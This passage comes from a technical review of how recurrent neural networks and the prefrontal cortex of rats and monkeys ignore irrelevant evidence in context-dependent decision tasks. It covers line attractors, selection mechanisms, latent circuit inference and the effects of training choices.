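Pagan and colleagues designed a task to measure these differences. A rat hears 5 ms tones played at random times over 1.3 s, at about 40 per second. Each tone comes from the left or right speaker and is either low (6.5 kHz) or high (14 kHz). In the location context, the rat must turn towards the side that played more tones. In the frequency context, it must turn right if more tones were high and left if more were low. A distinctive sound and light pattern signals the context, which stays the same for at least 30 trials. Most rats learned the task in two to five months and could switch rules within four trials of a context change.

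The researchers recorded 3,495 putative single neurons from seven rats, with between 54 and 2,047 neurons per rat. Five rats had electrodes in the frontal orienting fields, a possible counterpart of the area recorded in the monkeys, and two had them in the medial prefrontal cortex. The angle between the choice axes in the two contexts averaged 1.6° and was not significantly different from zero in six of the seven rats, so the assumption of parallel lines was reasonable.

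To estimate the response to a single pulse, Pagan and colleagues modelled each neuron's spike count in 20 ms bins as a sum of contributions from choice, context, time in the trial and all recent pulses. They projected the estimated pulse responses onto the choice axis, subtracted the response in the irrelevant context from that in the relevant one, and fitted a straight line to the difference. A flat line indicated direct input modulation, and a rising line indicated a larger share of the other two mechanisms.

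The slopes varied widely between rats that all performed well. They also differed between location and frequency within the same rat, with no apparent correlation, so how a rat selected one feature did not predict how it selected the other. Behaviour varied too. In 18 rats, the researchers estimated how strongly evidence from each 50 ms of the stimulus influenced the choice. The difference in this influence between contexts usually shrank towards the end of the stimulus, but by different amounts.

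The theory predicts that a steeper rise in the neural measure should accompany a steeper fall in the behavioural one. Across the seven rats and two features, the correlation was −0.73 (P < 0.01). It was −0.71 for each feature separately, but with only seven points each, the evidence was weaker (P < 0.1). Pagan and colleagues estimated the neural slopes from pulses in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural slopes from pulses in the second half, so noise in one set of pulses could not create the correlation by itself. Fourteen points from seven animals are a small sample, but the theory had predicted the direction of the correlation and given a reason for it.

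This result concerns only the speed of selection. Pagan and colleagues could not distinguish indirect input modulation from selection-vector modulation in the rats. Doing so would require estimating the selection vector in each context, for example by fitting linear models to population activity, as in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. Recurrent dynamics much faster than the 20 ms bins would also look like direct input modulation. Pagan and colleagues consider this unlikely in most rats because the measured speeds varied smoothly across animals.

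### Engineering a chosen mechanism

Training by backpropagation produced much less variety. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 tanh units on the pulse task, each from different random weights. The networks lay most densely near the selection-vector corner of the triangle when linearised in firing rates. Mante and colleagues' conclusion about trained networks therefore largely holds after the change of variables, even though their original analysis could not have given any other answer.

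Pagan and colleagues then altered trained networks to select evidence in other ways. They changed only the weights that carry evidence into the units. The fixed points, found with the evidence off, do not depend on these weights, and neither do the selection vectors. Let w be the vector of input weights for one feature, and let g₁ and g₂ be the units' sensitivities when that feature is relevant and irrelevant. The effective input in each context is w ⊙ g, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every quantity in the decomposition is then a dot product with w:

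- selection-vector modulation is w·(Δs ⊙ ḡ);
- direct input modulation is w·(r ⊙ Δg);
- indirect input modulation is w·(s̄⊥ ⊙ Δg), where s̄⊥ is the part of s̄ at right angles to the line;
- the lasting effect of the irrelevant input is w·(s₂ ⊙ g₂), which must be zero.

To build a network that uses only direct input modulation, for example, the designer aligns w as closely as possible with r ⊙ Δg while keeping it at right angles to the other three vectors. This is easy with 100 weights to choose. Combining the pure solutions gives networks at any other point in the triangle, and the designer can choose the mechanism for each feature independently.

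Networks across the whole range performed the task and produced average trajectories like those in the rats and monkeys, in which both relevant and irrelevant evidence separated the curves. Mante and colleagues had used this kind of resemblance to link their network to the prefrontal cortex. The engineered networks show that it cannot identify the selection mechanism.

Fixed-point analysis of the recurrent dynamics alone cannot always determine how a network ignores irrelevant evidence. Two networks can have identical recurrent weights, fixed points and selection vectors but ignore irrelevant evidence in different ways, so the analyst also needs the effective inputs.

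### The connectivity each mechanism needs

Zhang, Feng and Min, in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, approached the same distinction by restricting the recurrent weights. They wrote the weight matrix as a sum of R simple pieces,

J = (1/N)(m₁n₁ᵀ + … + m_R n_Rᵀ).

Each piece takes the dot product of the firing rates with a pattern n and feeds the result back along a pattern m. If the R pieces are independent, the matrix has rank R.

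With one piece, the Jacobian in firing rates is −I + (1/N)G m nᵀ, where G is a diagonal matrix of the units' sensitivities. Multiplying it from the left by nᵀ gives

(−1 + nᵀGm/N) nᵀ.

On a line attractor the number in brackets is zero, so n is the left eigenvector of the slow mode. The cue can change G but not n, so the selection vector has the same direction in both contexts. A rank-one network can therefore select evidence only by input modulation. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 such networks of 512 units, which solved the task by turning the effective inputs towards or away from a fixed selection vector.

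The proof applies when the network's state is expressed in firing rates. When the state is expressed in activations, the left eigenvector is Gn, and the cue can change its direction. The earlier four-unit example is a rank-one network, which is why its selection vector changed in activations but stayed fixed in firing rates.

Selection-vector modulation in firing rates requires an intermediate step between the input and the decision. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network of 30,000 units in which each kind of evidence drives an intermediate pattern of activity, and that pattern drives the decision. The cue changes only the coupling between the intermediate pattern and the decision, so the selection vector changes direction while the input stays the same.

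A network can also combine this two-step route with a one-step route from input to decision. Let α be the strength of the one-step route, β the coupling from the input to the intermediate pattern, and γ the coupling from there to the decision. The lasting effect of a unit pulse is α + βγ, and its change between contexts is

(Δα + γ̄Δβ) + β̄Δγ.

The terms in brackets are input modulation, and the last term is selection-vector modulation. For example, suppose α and γ are both 1 in the relevant context and 0 in the irrelevant one, while β is always 1. The lasting effect falls from 2 to 0, and each mechanism accounts for half of the change. Zhang and colleagues showed that this definition agrees with the one Pagan and colleagues use.

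The extra step also takes time. In their linearised model, after one unit time constant, activity along the decision pattern reaches 63% of its final value through the one-step route but only 26% through the two-step route. After three time constants, it reaches 95% and 80%, respectively.

A network with more patterns has more possible routes of two or more steps, so Zhang and colleagues expected selection-vector modulation to increase with the dimensionality of the weights. They measured dimensionality as the sum of the squared singular values of J divided by the square of the largest. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and higher when several patterns matter. Across 3,892 networks trained without a limit on rank, it had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the share of selection-vector modulation.

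Few experiments can measure all the weights, but an index of selection-vector modulation can also be computed from activity. In a network with only an input and a decision variable, a unit's response to a pulse combines a fading trace with a lasting change. Intermediate patterns add responses that rise after the pulse and fall again before the choice. The index is the proportion of variance in these additional transient responses, and it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection-vector modulation.

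The index worked because almost all the variation in the trained networks was relevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues could make it fail by adding activity that did not contribute to the decision, and a real brain area probably contains such activity. They also built two networks with identical activity but different mechanisms, which no measure of activity alone could distinguish. They therefore argue that experiments may also need perturbations and information about connectivity.

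### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, looked for the connections that carry out the selection. They model the activity y of many units as a mixture of a few variables x, which themselves form a small recurrent network:

y = Qx,  dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u),  z = w_out x.

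Here u is the task input, z is the choice output, and f sets negative values to zero. The columns of Q are patterns across the large network, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The fitting procedure adjusts Q and the small circuit's weights together to reproduce the recorded activity and the choices. The variables must generate one another's activity and perform the task, as well as correlate with the evidence.

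The circuit for the context-dependent task had eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Langdon and Engel fitted it to trained networks of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory. In their main example, the circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in activity on test data. Each motion or colour node excited the matching choice node, and each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature. The large network's responses to irrelevant evidence were weak along the corresponding patterns.

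Langdon and Engel compared the circuit with the large network's weights W, because a circuit can fit the activity well even if the network works differently. If the circuit is right, QᵀWQ should equal w_rec. The two matrices had a correlation of 0.89, although the fitting procedure did not use W.

They then used the circuit to predict the effects of damage. Changing the connection from node j to node i corresponds to adding a multiple of q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q, so it changes many weights slightly. They predicted that weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes would make choices depend on colour in the motion context, and that weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node would reduce right choices in the colour context. Both effects occurred in the large network. These are strong tests because a circuit that merely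 resembled the network's activity would not be expected to predict the effects of changing the network's weights.

To see whether other networks used the same mechanism, Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from different random weights and fitted each one 100 times. The ten best fits to each network had nearly the same connections, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the best fit and the others. The connections varied more between networks, which formed three clusters. In two of the clusters, the connections favoured some stimuli over others, but inhibition of irrelevant evidence appeared in all three.

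### Two descriptions of one network

This inhibition seems to contradict Mante and colleagues, who found irrelevant evidence at about full strength in their network. However, both observations can hold in the same system. Consider

da/dt = −a + u,  db/dt = −b + ca,  dy/dt = 2b,

where u is the evidence, a is the activity where it arrives, b is an intermediate variable and y is the running total. The cue sets c to 1 when the evidence is relevant and to 0 when it is not. In the order (a, b, y), a pulse displaces the state by (1, 0, 0) in both contexts. The selection vector is (2, 2, 1) in the relevant context and (0, 2, 1) in the irrelevant one. The lasting effects are therefore 2 and 0, entirely through selection-vector modulation.

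Under steady evidence, a settles at u in both contexts, while b settles at u in the relevant context and 0 in the irrelevant one. Two analysts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network, each correct about a different direction in state space. One who looks for activity that tracks the evidence regardless of context will find a and conclude that nothing suppresses irrelevant evidence, while one who looks for the activity that directly drives the running total will find b and conclude that the network suppresses irrelevant evidence completely.

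Langdon and Engel showed a similar difference in one of their trained networks. They trained a linear decoder to estimate motion coherence from the units' activity. The motion signal was equally strong along the decoder's axis in both contexts, but it was much weaker along the latent circuit's motion axis when motion was irrelevant. When they stimulated the network with the same strength along each axis, stimulation along the circuit's axis shifted choices in the motion context, but stimulation along the decoder's axis had little effect. A direction can therefore contain accurate information about the evidence without having much influence on the decision.

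They also repeated the fixed-point analysis on their networks and found the selection-vector mechanism that Mante and colleagues had described. In their view, this mechanism is a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit, whose connections produce the selection.

Pagan and colleagues classify an idealised version of the circuit as pure indirect input modulation, based on a description in firing rates. Inhibition pushes an irrelevant sensory node below its threshold, so the node's sensitivity and effective input fall to zero. The displacement this input would have caused lies along the node's axis, at right angles to the choice axis. Linearised in activations, the same circuit would count as selection-vector modulation. In both descriptions, the context acts through the recurrent network, and nothing needs to block the evidence before it arrives.

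The remaining disagreement is about how far irrelevant evidence gets through the network. If it reaches at full strength the variables that drive the decision, the network has to discard it as the state relaxes towards the line. In Langdon and Engel's networks, inhibition weakens it earlier, in the sensory variables that drive the choice. The fixed points and selection vector alone are not enough to determine which happens, because an irrelevant pulse can have no lasting effect in either case.

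### Suppression in monkey prefrontal cortex

Langdon and Engel fitted the same kind of circuit to the monkey recordings that Mante and colleagues analysed. They used average responses on correct trials from 483 neurons in one monkey and 323 in the other, across 72 combinations of context, motion and colour. Along the circuit's sensory axes, responses to irrelevant evidence were significantly weaker in both animals. The inferred connections again included inhibition from context nodes to irrelevant sensory nodes.

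The circuit fitted the activity within the chosen subspace well, with r² values of 0.88 and 0.76 on test data, but that subspace contained only 11% and 7% of the total variance in the neurons' responses.

The earlier analyses had shown little suppression in the same recordings. To explain the difference, Langdon and Engel refitted the model with its recurrent connections set to zero, so the variables could not influence one another. Like the earlier analyses, this version yielded axes with much less suppression, and its subspace contained only 0.6% and 1.1% of the variance. The recordings therefore contain both kinds of axis, and the choice of model determines which one an analyst finds.

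Error trials help show which axes matter for behaviour. If a failure to suppress irrelevant evidence causes some mistakes, that evidence should be stronger on error trials where the two features favour opposite choices. It was stronger on these trials in both contexts and in both monkeys. Langdon and Engel had fitted the model only to correct trials, so this was a test on new data. The result is still a correlation, because they could not stimulate the monkeys' neurons along these axes as they had stimulated the artificial network.

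The fit also does not determine where the suppression begins. The model receives the same motion and colour inputs in both contexts, so it can reproduce differences in the responses only through its own connections. If an earlier brain area had already weakened the irrelevant evidence, this could appear in the fitted circuit as inhibition from the context nodes. Recordings from the areas that supply the evidence, or a model whose inputs can also change with context, would help distinguish these possibilities.

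## How training choices change the dynamics a network learns

The line attractor in Mante and colleagues' main network depended partly on how they trained it. They also trained two variants with the same kind of architecture but different demands, and neither formed a line attractor.

### Urgency and instability

The main network had to give its answer only at the end of the stimulus, whereas the urgency variant was trained to match a target output at every moment. This target came from a race between two running sums, one for each choice, each with its own bound. An urgency signal made both sums drift steadily towards their bounds even without evidence, so decisions came quickly. The network had to reproduce only the sum for choice 1. An additional input controlled the urgency signal, and both this input and the evidence switched off once a sum reached its bound.

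In each context, the trained network has a single stable fixed point, at the bound for choice 1. A curve of slow points leads to this fixed point, and the slow directions at these points are aligned. But the state drifts strongly along the curve, so Mante and colleagues do not count the curve as an approximate line attractor.

A one-line model explains why this target rules out a line of resting states. Let y be the running sum for choice 1, m the urgency and e the evidence per unit of time:

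dy/dt = m + e, until y reaches 1.

With m = 0.01 and no evidence, y should climb from 0 to 0.75 during a stimulus of 75 time units. A line attractor would hold y at 0, and the training error would grow. If the evidence is +0.01 or +0.02, y reaches the bound after 50 or 33 time units, respectively, and stops there. If the evidence is −0.02 or −0.03, y ends at −0.75 or −1.5. The network's trajectories had the same asymmetry, converging on one point for choice 1 but ending at positions ordered by coherence for choice 2.

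For the instability variant, Mante and colleagues trained only on strong evidence and removed the network's internal noise. The trained network had a saddle point between two attractors. Their explanation is that, without noise, accurate choices do not require prolonged accumulation.

Suppose a stimulus provides 75 independent samples of evidence, each with standard deviation 1. A perfect integrator weights them all equally. A network that integrates with a saddle whose eigenvalue is 0.05 per sample gives more weight to early samples, which makes its choice only as reliable as an equally weighted sum of about 38 samples.

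| Mean of each sample | Accuracy of a perfect sum | Accuracy at the saddle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 73% |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

When evidence is weak, the saddle lowers accuracy by eight percentage points, which creates pressure during training to remove the instability. When evidence is strong, the saddle adds about one error per thousand trials. A saddle also moves the output quickly to +1 or −1, the target values.

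In all three networks, the state moves along a slow direction as the choice develops, and an input's effect on the choice depends on its projection onto the selection vector. Mante and colleagues conclude that near-perfect integration is not a core feature of their selection mechanism. The changes they made to the training demands altered the structure along the slow direction but not the selection rule. The agreement across the networks is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because their linearisation in activations could not have revealed input modulation, and they describe only one network of each kind.

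### Comparing thousands of networks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) made a much broader comparison in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained ordinary ("vanilla") recurrent networks and three gated architectures, the UGRNN, GRU and LSTM. Gates are learned signals that control how much of the old state each update keeps. The researchers combined each architecture with tanh or ReLU units (ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged), three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. With 30 random seeds for each of the 96 combinations, this gave 2,880 networks per task.

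The tasks were the three-bit memory, sine-wave generation and context-dependent integration. In the integration task, the network received two noisy streams for 30 time steps and had to output the running sum of the cued one. This is stricter than requiring a choice at the end, because the output has to take a continuous range of values instead of two.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' geometry by giving them identical inputs and measuring how well a linear transformation could match their activity. Their main measure, SVCCA, keeps the principal components that contain about 95% of each network's variance. It then finds the combinations of components that correlate best between each pair of networks and averages the correlations. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and by activation function on all three tasks.

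On the integration task, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other, as measured by SVCCA, than to tanh networks. A high SVCCA score between two networks, or between a network and a brain area, can therefore reflect the type of unit more than the computation.

To compare topology, they searched for fixed points with the cue on and the evidence off, then built graphs from them. In the memory task, each node was a fixed point, and each connection gave the probability, estimated from 100 runs, of moving from one point to another after a small displacement. These graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. In the integration task, the graph linked each fixed point to its nearest neighbours. All architectures had an approximate line attractor in each context, and the graphs clustered by activation function but not strongly by architecture.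 The universality in the paper's title is therefore least complete for the integration task, which is the most relevant to this report.

The graphs also omit much of what a line attractor depends on, including how little the state drifts along it. A chain of neighbouring slow points has the same graph whether the state drifts by 1% or 50% of the chain's length during a trial. The method can compare only networks with equal numbers of fixed points. This restriction is reasonable for eight separate memories but less so for a line, where the number of points found depends partly on the search method.

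The architectures also differed in their eigenvalues. Vanilla networks integrated the relevant input through a single mode with a discrete eigenvalue of 1, as in Mante and colleagues' account. Gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed modes one at a time, starting with those with the smallest eigenvalues, and measured how well the remaining linear system still integrated a unit input. Gated networks needed several modes to integrate the input, compared with one for vanilla networks.

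With several slow modes, one left eigenvector no longer determines what the network keeps. If w is the readout and rᵢ and lᵢ are the right and left eigenvectors of slow mode i, a pulse b changes the later output by

Σᵢ (w·rᵢ)(lᵢ·b).

An irrelevant pulse could contribute +0.5 through one mode and −0.5 through another, which would leave a lasting trace in the state but none in the output. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested only the relevant input in this analysis, so it is unclear whether gated networks discard irrelevant evidence or store it without affecting the output. An analyst can find out by computing each mode's contribution separately.

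### Training against the usual solution

Trained networks may agree because of the training method rather than the task. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce a small number of low-dimensional structures, such as fixed-point attractors, and to reuse them where possible. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan measured how uniform the usual solution is, then trained networks to avoid it.

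They began by training 40 ordinary networks of 128 tanh units on context-dependent integration, again with the running sum as the target. The initial recurrent weights had a standard deviation of g/√N, where N is the number of units and g is a gain set to 0.01, 0.5, 1 or 1.5, with ten seeds for each value. At a gain of 0.01 the units start almost unconnected, while large random tanh networks with a gain above 1 generate irregular activity even without input. All 40 networks still learned a line of slow points for each context, and a linear transformation of one network's activity predicted another's almost perfectly.

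Qian and Pehlevan then took one ordinary network as a reference and trained a new one with an extra term in its error:

total error = task error + 0.05 × S.

S is roughly the fraction of the variance in the reference network's firing rates that a linear combination of the new network's rates can predict. It excludes the part of each network's activity that affects the readout. Two networks that solve the task must produce the same output, so penalising similarity in that part would conflict with the task.

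The measured similarity between two networks also depends on which one's activity is used to predict the other's. Suppose the reference activity consists of one signal with variance 1, and a new network copies this signal and adds unrelated activity with variance 99. The reference would predict only 1% of the new network's activity, even though the new network contains the whole old solution. The new network's activity would predict 100% of the reference, because it includes the copy. Qian and Pehlevan penalised how well the new network's activity predicted the reference, and they show that several common similarity measures would have missed the copy.

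The penalised network solved the task with oscillating activity. Its trajectories differed between the two contexts mainly in shape, whereas ordinary networks separate the contexts into different regions of state space. None of its unstable, oscillatory fixed points had a mode that neither grows nor decays. A third network, penalised for similarity to both the reference network and this one, oscillated at a much higher frequency.

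The 40 ordinary networks were the baseline for how much solutions differ without the penalty. Dynamical similarity analysis, which was not used in training, compares how activity evolves over time. By this measure, the differences between penalised and ordinary networks were much larger than those due to initial gain. A linear decoder could read the context accurately from ordinary networks, but the first alternative needed a nonlinear decoder to reach similar accuracy.

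Qian and Pehlevan also tested whether the alternatives behaved differently outside their training conditions. Ordinary networks usually performed better at the noise levels and durations used in training. With very noisy evidence, the second alternative did moderately better than the ordinary population and still worked on longer trials. In another task, which required the network to remember an angle, the first alternative was clearly better when noise was high and the memory period was long, but clearly worse when the period was short. These differences make it unlikely that the alternatives are the usual solution in another form. The comparison used only one network from each round of the penalty, so it provides little evidence about whether oscillating solutions are generally more robust.

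### A memory that never rests

It may seem odd that a network can retain a sum without any state that stays still. Qian and Pehlevan compare their networks to a theory in which the difference in phase between two oscillations holds the memory. Let one oscillation have phase φ₁ and the other φ₂, with

dφ₁/dt = ω  and  dφ₂/dt = ω + e,

where ω is the shared frequency and e is the evidence. The difference φ₂ − φ₁ is then the running sum of e, as long as it stays within one cycle. Both phases keep advancing, so the system never rests. Yet a pulse that shifts φ₂ by 0.1 changes the difference by 0.1 permanently, just as a pulse shifts the state along a line attractor.

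In this system, the direction that neither grows nor decays lies along a moving trajectory, so it cannot be found from the eigenvalues at a fixed point. Examining the fixed points of the penalised networks therefore cannot show whether they store the sum in this way. A direct test would be to run one of these networks twice, with inputs that differ only by one small pulse, and track the difference between the two states. If part of the difference persists throughout the trial and depends on the size of the pulse, the network retains evidence along a neutral direction even though it has no line of fixed points.

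### Activation functions

Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, examined the activation function more closely. They used ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units (a sigmoid unit's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1). For each type, they trained 100 networks with Dale's law, which makes every unit either excitatory or inhibitory, and 100 without it. They analysed the 50 best networks of each of the six kinds and found similar results in the rest.

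Tolmachev and Engel's version of the context task required an output soon after the evidence began and did not penalise errors during the first 100 ms. The results are therefore more informative about how networks select evidence than about how long they accumulate it. They also searched for fixed points with the evidence on, at 50 combinations of context, relevant evidence and irrelevant evidence, so these points are not directly comparable with those on Mante and colleagues' line.

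In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the stable points formed two elongated clusters per context, one for each choice, with the unstable points in between. In tanh networks, the points spread almost evenly over a sheet, so the network's state still clearly reflected the irrelevant evidence. When Tolmachev and Engel shuffled the trained weights, the fixed points no longer distinguished the network types well, which suggests that training produced this difference. Trajectory shapes differed between the network types even when the networks were random, and training increased that difference.

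They then fitted latent circuits to the ten best networks of each kind. ReLU and sigmoid networks inhibited irrelevant evidence, as Langdon and Engel had already found, but tanh networks used saturation. In tanh networks, the cue drives the irrelevant nodes close to their maximum output and the relevant nodes close to their minimum, and the two outputs cancel at the readout. Further positive input then hardly changes the irrelevant nodes, but it moves the relevant nodes into the range where they respond strongly.

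This numerical example illustrates the two mechanisms without feedback between nodes. The cue sets the relevant tanh node at −2 and the irrelevant one at +2, and subtracts 1.5 from the input to the irrelevant ReLU node.

| Evidence | Relevant tanh node | Irrelevant tanh node | Irrelevant ReLU node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.964 | 0.964 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.762 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 2.5 |

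Inhibition blocks irrelevant evidence only up to a certain strength, whereas saturation blocks positive evidence of any strength. When Tolmachev and Engel raised irrelevant evidence above its training range, it influenced the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks, as expected from the circuits. This is good evidence that the circuits capture a real difference in mechanism.

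Whether saturation blocks irrelevant evidence depends on the input format. Tolmachev and Engel used separate channels for left and right evidence, with mean values that were never negative. With the signed inputs that Mante and colleagues used, irrelevant evidence of −2 would bring the irrelevant tanh node from +2 back to 0, where it is most sensitive. A tanh network with signed inputs would need some other way to cancel this effect, so researchers should vary the activation function and input format together.

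Activation functions can also affect how a network stores evidence. Tolmachev and Engel point out that a single tanh unit with strong self-excitation can hold either of two states, but a single ReLU unit cannot. As in the earlier feedback example, an active ReLU unit holds its value only if its feedback strength is exactly 1, whereas a tanh unit with a feedback strength of 2 settles at about +1.9 or −1.9. Because tanh units saturate, they provide a choice point at each end of a line, while a ReLU network must create these limits through its connections.

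Tolmachev and Engel argue that shared topology is not enough to show that networks share a solution, because a graph leaves out the positions of the fixed points. They also note that the earlier graphs differed between ReLU and tanh networks on context-dependent integration. The two studies are compatible on this task, because networks of many kinds can have a line of slow points while the surrounding circuits select evidence differently and fail under different conditions. Pagan and colleagues found that ordinary training covers only part of the range of possible mechanisms, but they used tanh networks. Repeating the work with ReLU units would show how much of this limitation comes from the activation function.

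### Usual solutions and required ones

The claim that gradient training usually finds a line attractor is about frequency, so more training runs can support it. With only a few seeds, fairly common alternatives could be missed. If ten independent runs all produce the same structure, the 95% upper limit on the frequency of other structures is about 26%. With 40 runs, it is about 7%. These limits apply only to the training procedure that generated the runs, so they don't carry over when the target or the noise changes.

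The penalised networks perform context-dependent integration without a line attractor, so the task does not require one. Only a narrower claim could still be true, for example that a network with a given number of units needs a line attractor to reach a given accuracy. That remains possible because ordinary networks perform slightly better than penalised ones under training conditions.

In the running-sum task, two trials with the same cue but different sums so far must put the network in different states. If both trials receive identical evidence from then on, their correct outputs will continue to differ, so their states must already differ. It doesn't follow that either state must stay still when the evidence stops. If the network has to give only a final choice, two sums need different states only if the same further evidence could lead them to different choices.

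Stronger conclusions require additional assumptions. For example, Ságodi and colleagues assume that states correspond almost one to one with stored values. An oscillating memory violates this assumption because the same value corresponds to different states at different times.

How much the solutions vary also depends on the task. Qian and Pehlevan cite *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) and *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) as work in which changing seeds, initial weights or architecture was enough to produce qualitatively different solutions. They give timing tasks as an example in which ordinary networks already vary. Uniform results on context-dependent integration are therefore no reason to expect uniform results on other tasks.

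Before calling a structure the solution to a task, an analyst should vary at least the following.

| Training choice | Versions to compare | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | signed inputs; separate non-negative channels | saturation blocks only one sign of input |
| Evidence and noise | strong evidence alone; weak evidence with internal noise | strong, noise-free training can produce a saddle |
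| Target | final choice; running sum; running sum with urgency | an urgency target replaces resting states with drift |
| Units and architecture | tanh, ReLU and sigmoid; vanilla and gated | circuits and the number of slow modes differ |
| Initial weights | several gains, with at least ten seeds each | ten seeds can miss a solution that arises in a quarter of runs |
| Similarity penalty | none; a penalty against the usual solution | ordinary training may never reach the alternatives |

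All versions of the network should reach similar accuracy at every coherence, since one that has learned the difficult trials badly may have different dynamics for that reason alone. If the budget is limited, varying the target, the noise and the activation function should take priority over running more seeds. In the context task, 40 ordinary runs produced one kind of solution, while a single change to the target or to the noise and evidence replaced the line attractor.

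## Comparing trained networks with prefrontal population activity

Networks with quite different dynamics can solve the context-dependent task, so good performance is weak evidence that a network makes decisions the way a brain does. Mante and colleagues also compared their network's activity with recordings from monkeys performing the task, which is the main reason to treat the network as a model of the prefrontal cortex.

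### Recordings from two monkeys

Mante and colleagues recorded from two macaques, monkey A and monkey F, in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select and produce saccades. Monkey A completed 163,187 trials in 80 sessions, and monkey F completed 123,550 trials in 60. The analysis covered 388 single units, each probably one neuron, and 1,014 multi-units, which combine spikes from several neurons that the recording could not separate. Most of the units were recorded in different sessions, so the study's "population" combines recordings from many days.

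Most units responded to a mixture of choice, motion, colour and context. Some responded to only one of these variables, but they did not form separate groups, so sorting the units into "motion cells" and "choice cells" would have explained little. Mante and colleagues instead looked for meaningful directions in the state space of the whole population.

### Targeted dimensionality reduction

They developed a method for this, called targeted dimensionality reduction, which works as follows.

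1. Sort each unit's correct trials by context, motion, colour and choice, and average its firing rate at each moment for each combination. Put the averages of all the units together, as if the electrodes had recorded them at the same time.
2. Run a principal component analysis on these averages, which finds the patterns across units that account for the most variance. Keep the first 12 patterns and discard the rest as noise.
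3. Use linear regression to estimate how strongly each unit's firing rate depends on choice, motion, colour and context. The coefficients for one variable, one per unit, form a vector in state space. Keep the part of this vector that lies within the 12 patterns, at the time when it is longest.
4. Make the four vectors perpendicular to one another, starting with choice. These are the task axes.
5. Project the averages onto the axes, which gives one trajectory for each condition.

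The fourth step affects how the plots should be read. Suppose two units have choice coefficients of 3 and 4 and motion coefficients of 2 and 1. The choice axis is then (0.6, 0.8). The motion vector (2, 1) has a component of 2 along the choice axis. Removing that component leaves (0.8, −0.6), which becomes the motion axis. Motion evidence moves the state by only 1 along this axis, although its full effect has a length of 2.24. The motion axis therefore shows only the part of the motion signal that is perpendicular to the choice axis.

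Mante and colleagues tested the method on their trained network, where they knew the true directions. The estimated choice direction closely matched the line attractor in both contexts. The estimated motion vector was close to the true motion input when motion was irrelevant. When motion was relevant, the vector leaned strongly towards the choice axis because it also included the effect of the motion evidence the network had already accumulated. Making the axes perpendicular removes this lean. The method also gave consistent results on the monkey data. When Mante and colleagues randomly split the trials into two halves, the trajectories from one half explained 94% of the variance in the other.

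Even reliable averages can obscure what happens on single trials. Suppose the state jumps from 0 to 1 along the choice axis at a random time between 100 and 700 ms, with every time equally likely. The average rises in a straight line and reaches 0.5 at 400 ms, although the state is never at 0.5 on any single trial. Gradual movement along a line attractor and a sudden jump between two attractors can therefore produce the same average. Combining units from different sessions also removes any information about which units fluctuated together on a given trial.

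### Four features of the population activity

Mante and colleagues identified four features in the trajectories, and their trained network reproduced all of them. The network's design guaranteed part of the match, so the match is more informative for some features than for others.

| Feature | In the monkeys | Origin in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Choice axis | activity moves gradually in opposite directions for the two choices, and the signal outlasts the dots | training |
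| Separate input axes | motion and colour push activity away from the choice axis, further when the evidence is stronger | separate inputs by design; their directions from training |
| Stable axes | choice, motion and colour keep nearly the same directions in both contexts | input axes by design; choice axis from training |
| Separate contexts | trajectories in the two contexts occupy different regions along a context axis | mostly the constant context inputs |

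The cue does not change the weights that carry evidence into the network, so the stable input axes are an assumption of the model. The constant context inputs also make some separation between contexts almost inevitable. The shared choice axis is more informative, because the training target did not require the network to accumulate motion and colour along the same direction.

The plots of the network and the cortex also use slightly different axes. Mante and colleagues calculated the network's axes from its weights, but they had to estimate the cortical axes from activity. Their test of the activity-based method on the network suggests that this difference has little effect on the plane in which motion and choice appear.

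### Three simpler mechanisms

The recordings counted against three simpler explanations of how the monkeys ignored irrelevant evidence. One of them, early selection, assumes that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex and that relevant evidence pushes activity directly along the choice axis. It therefore predicts straight trajectories along the choice axis, with no trace of the irrelevant evidence. The recorded trajectories were curved instead, and irrelevant evidence deflected them almost as much as relevant evidence did.

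In monkey A, strong irrelevant motion (50% coherence on average) deflected activity further along the motion axis than relevant motion of intermediate strength (15%). If the deflection is proportional to coherence, at least 30% of the irrelevant signal remained. If choices depended only on the size of this signal, strong irrelevant motion should have influenced them at least as much as the intermediate relevant motion did, but it had almost no effect. A weaker signal alone therefore could not explain the behaviour, at least as measured along this axis.

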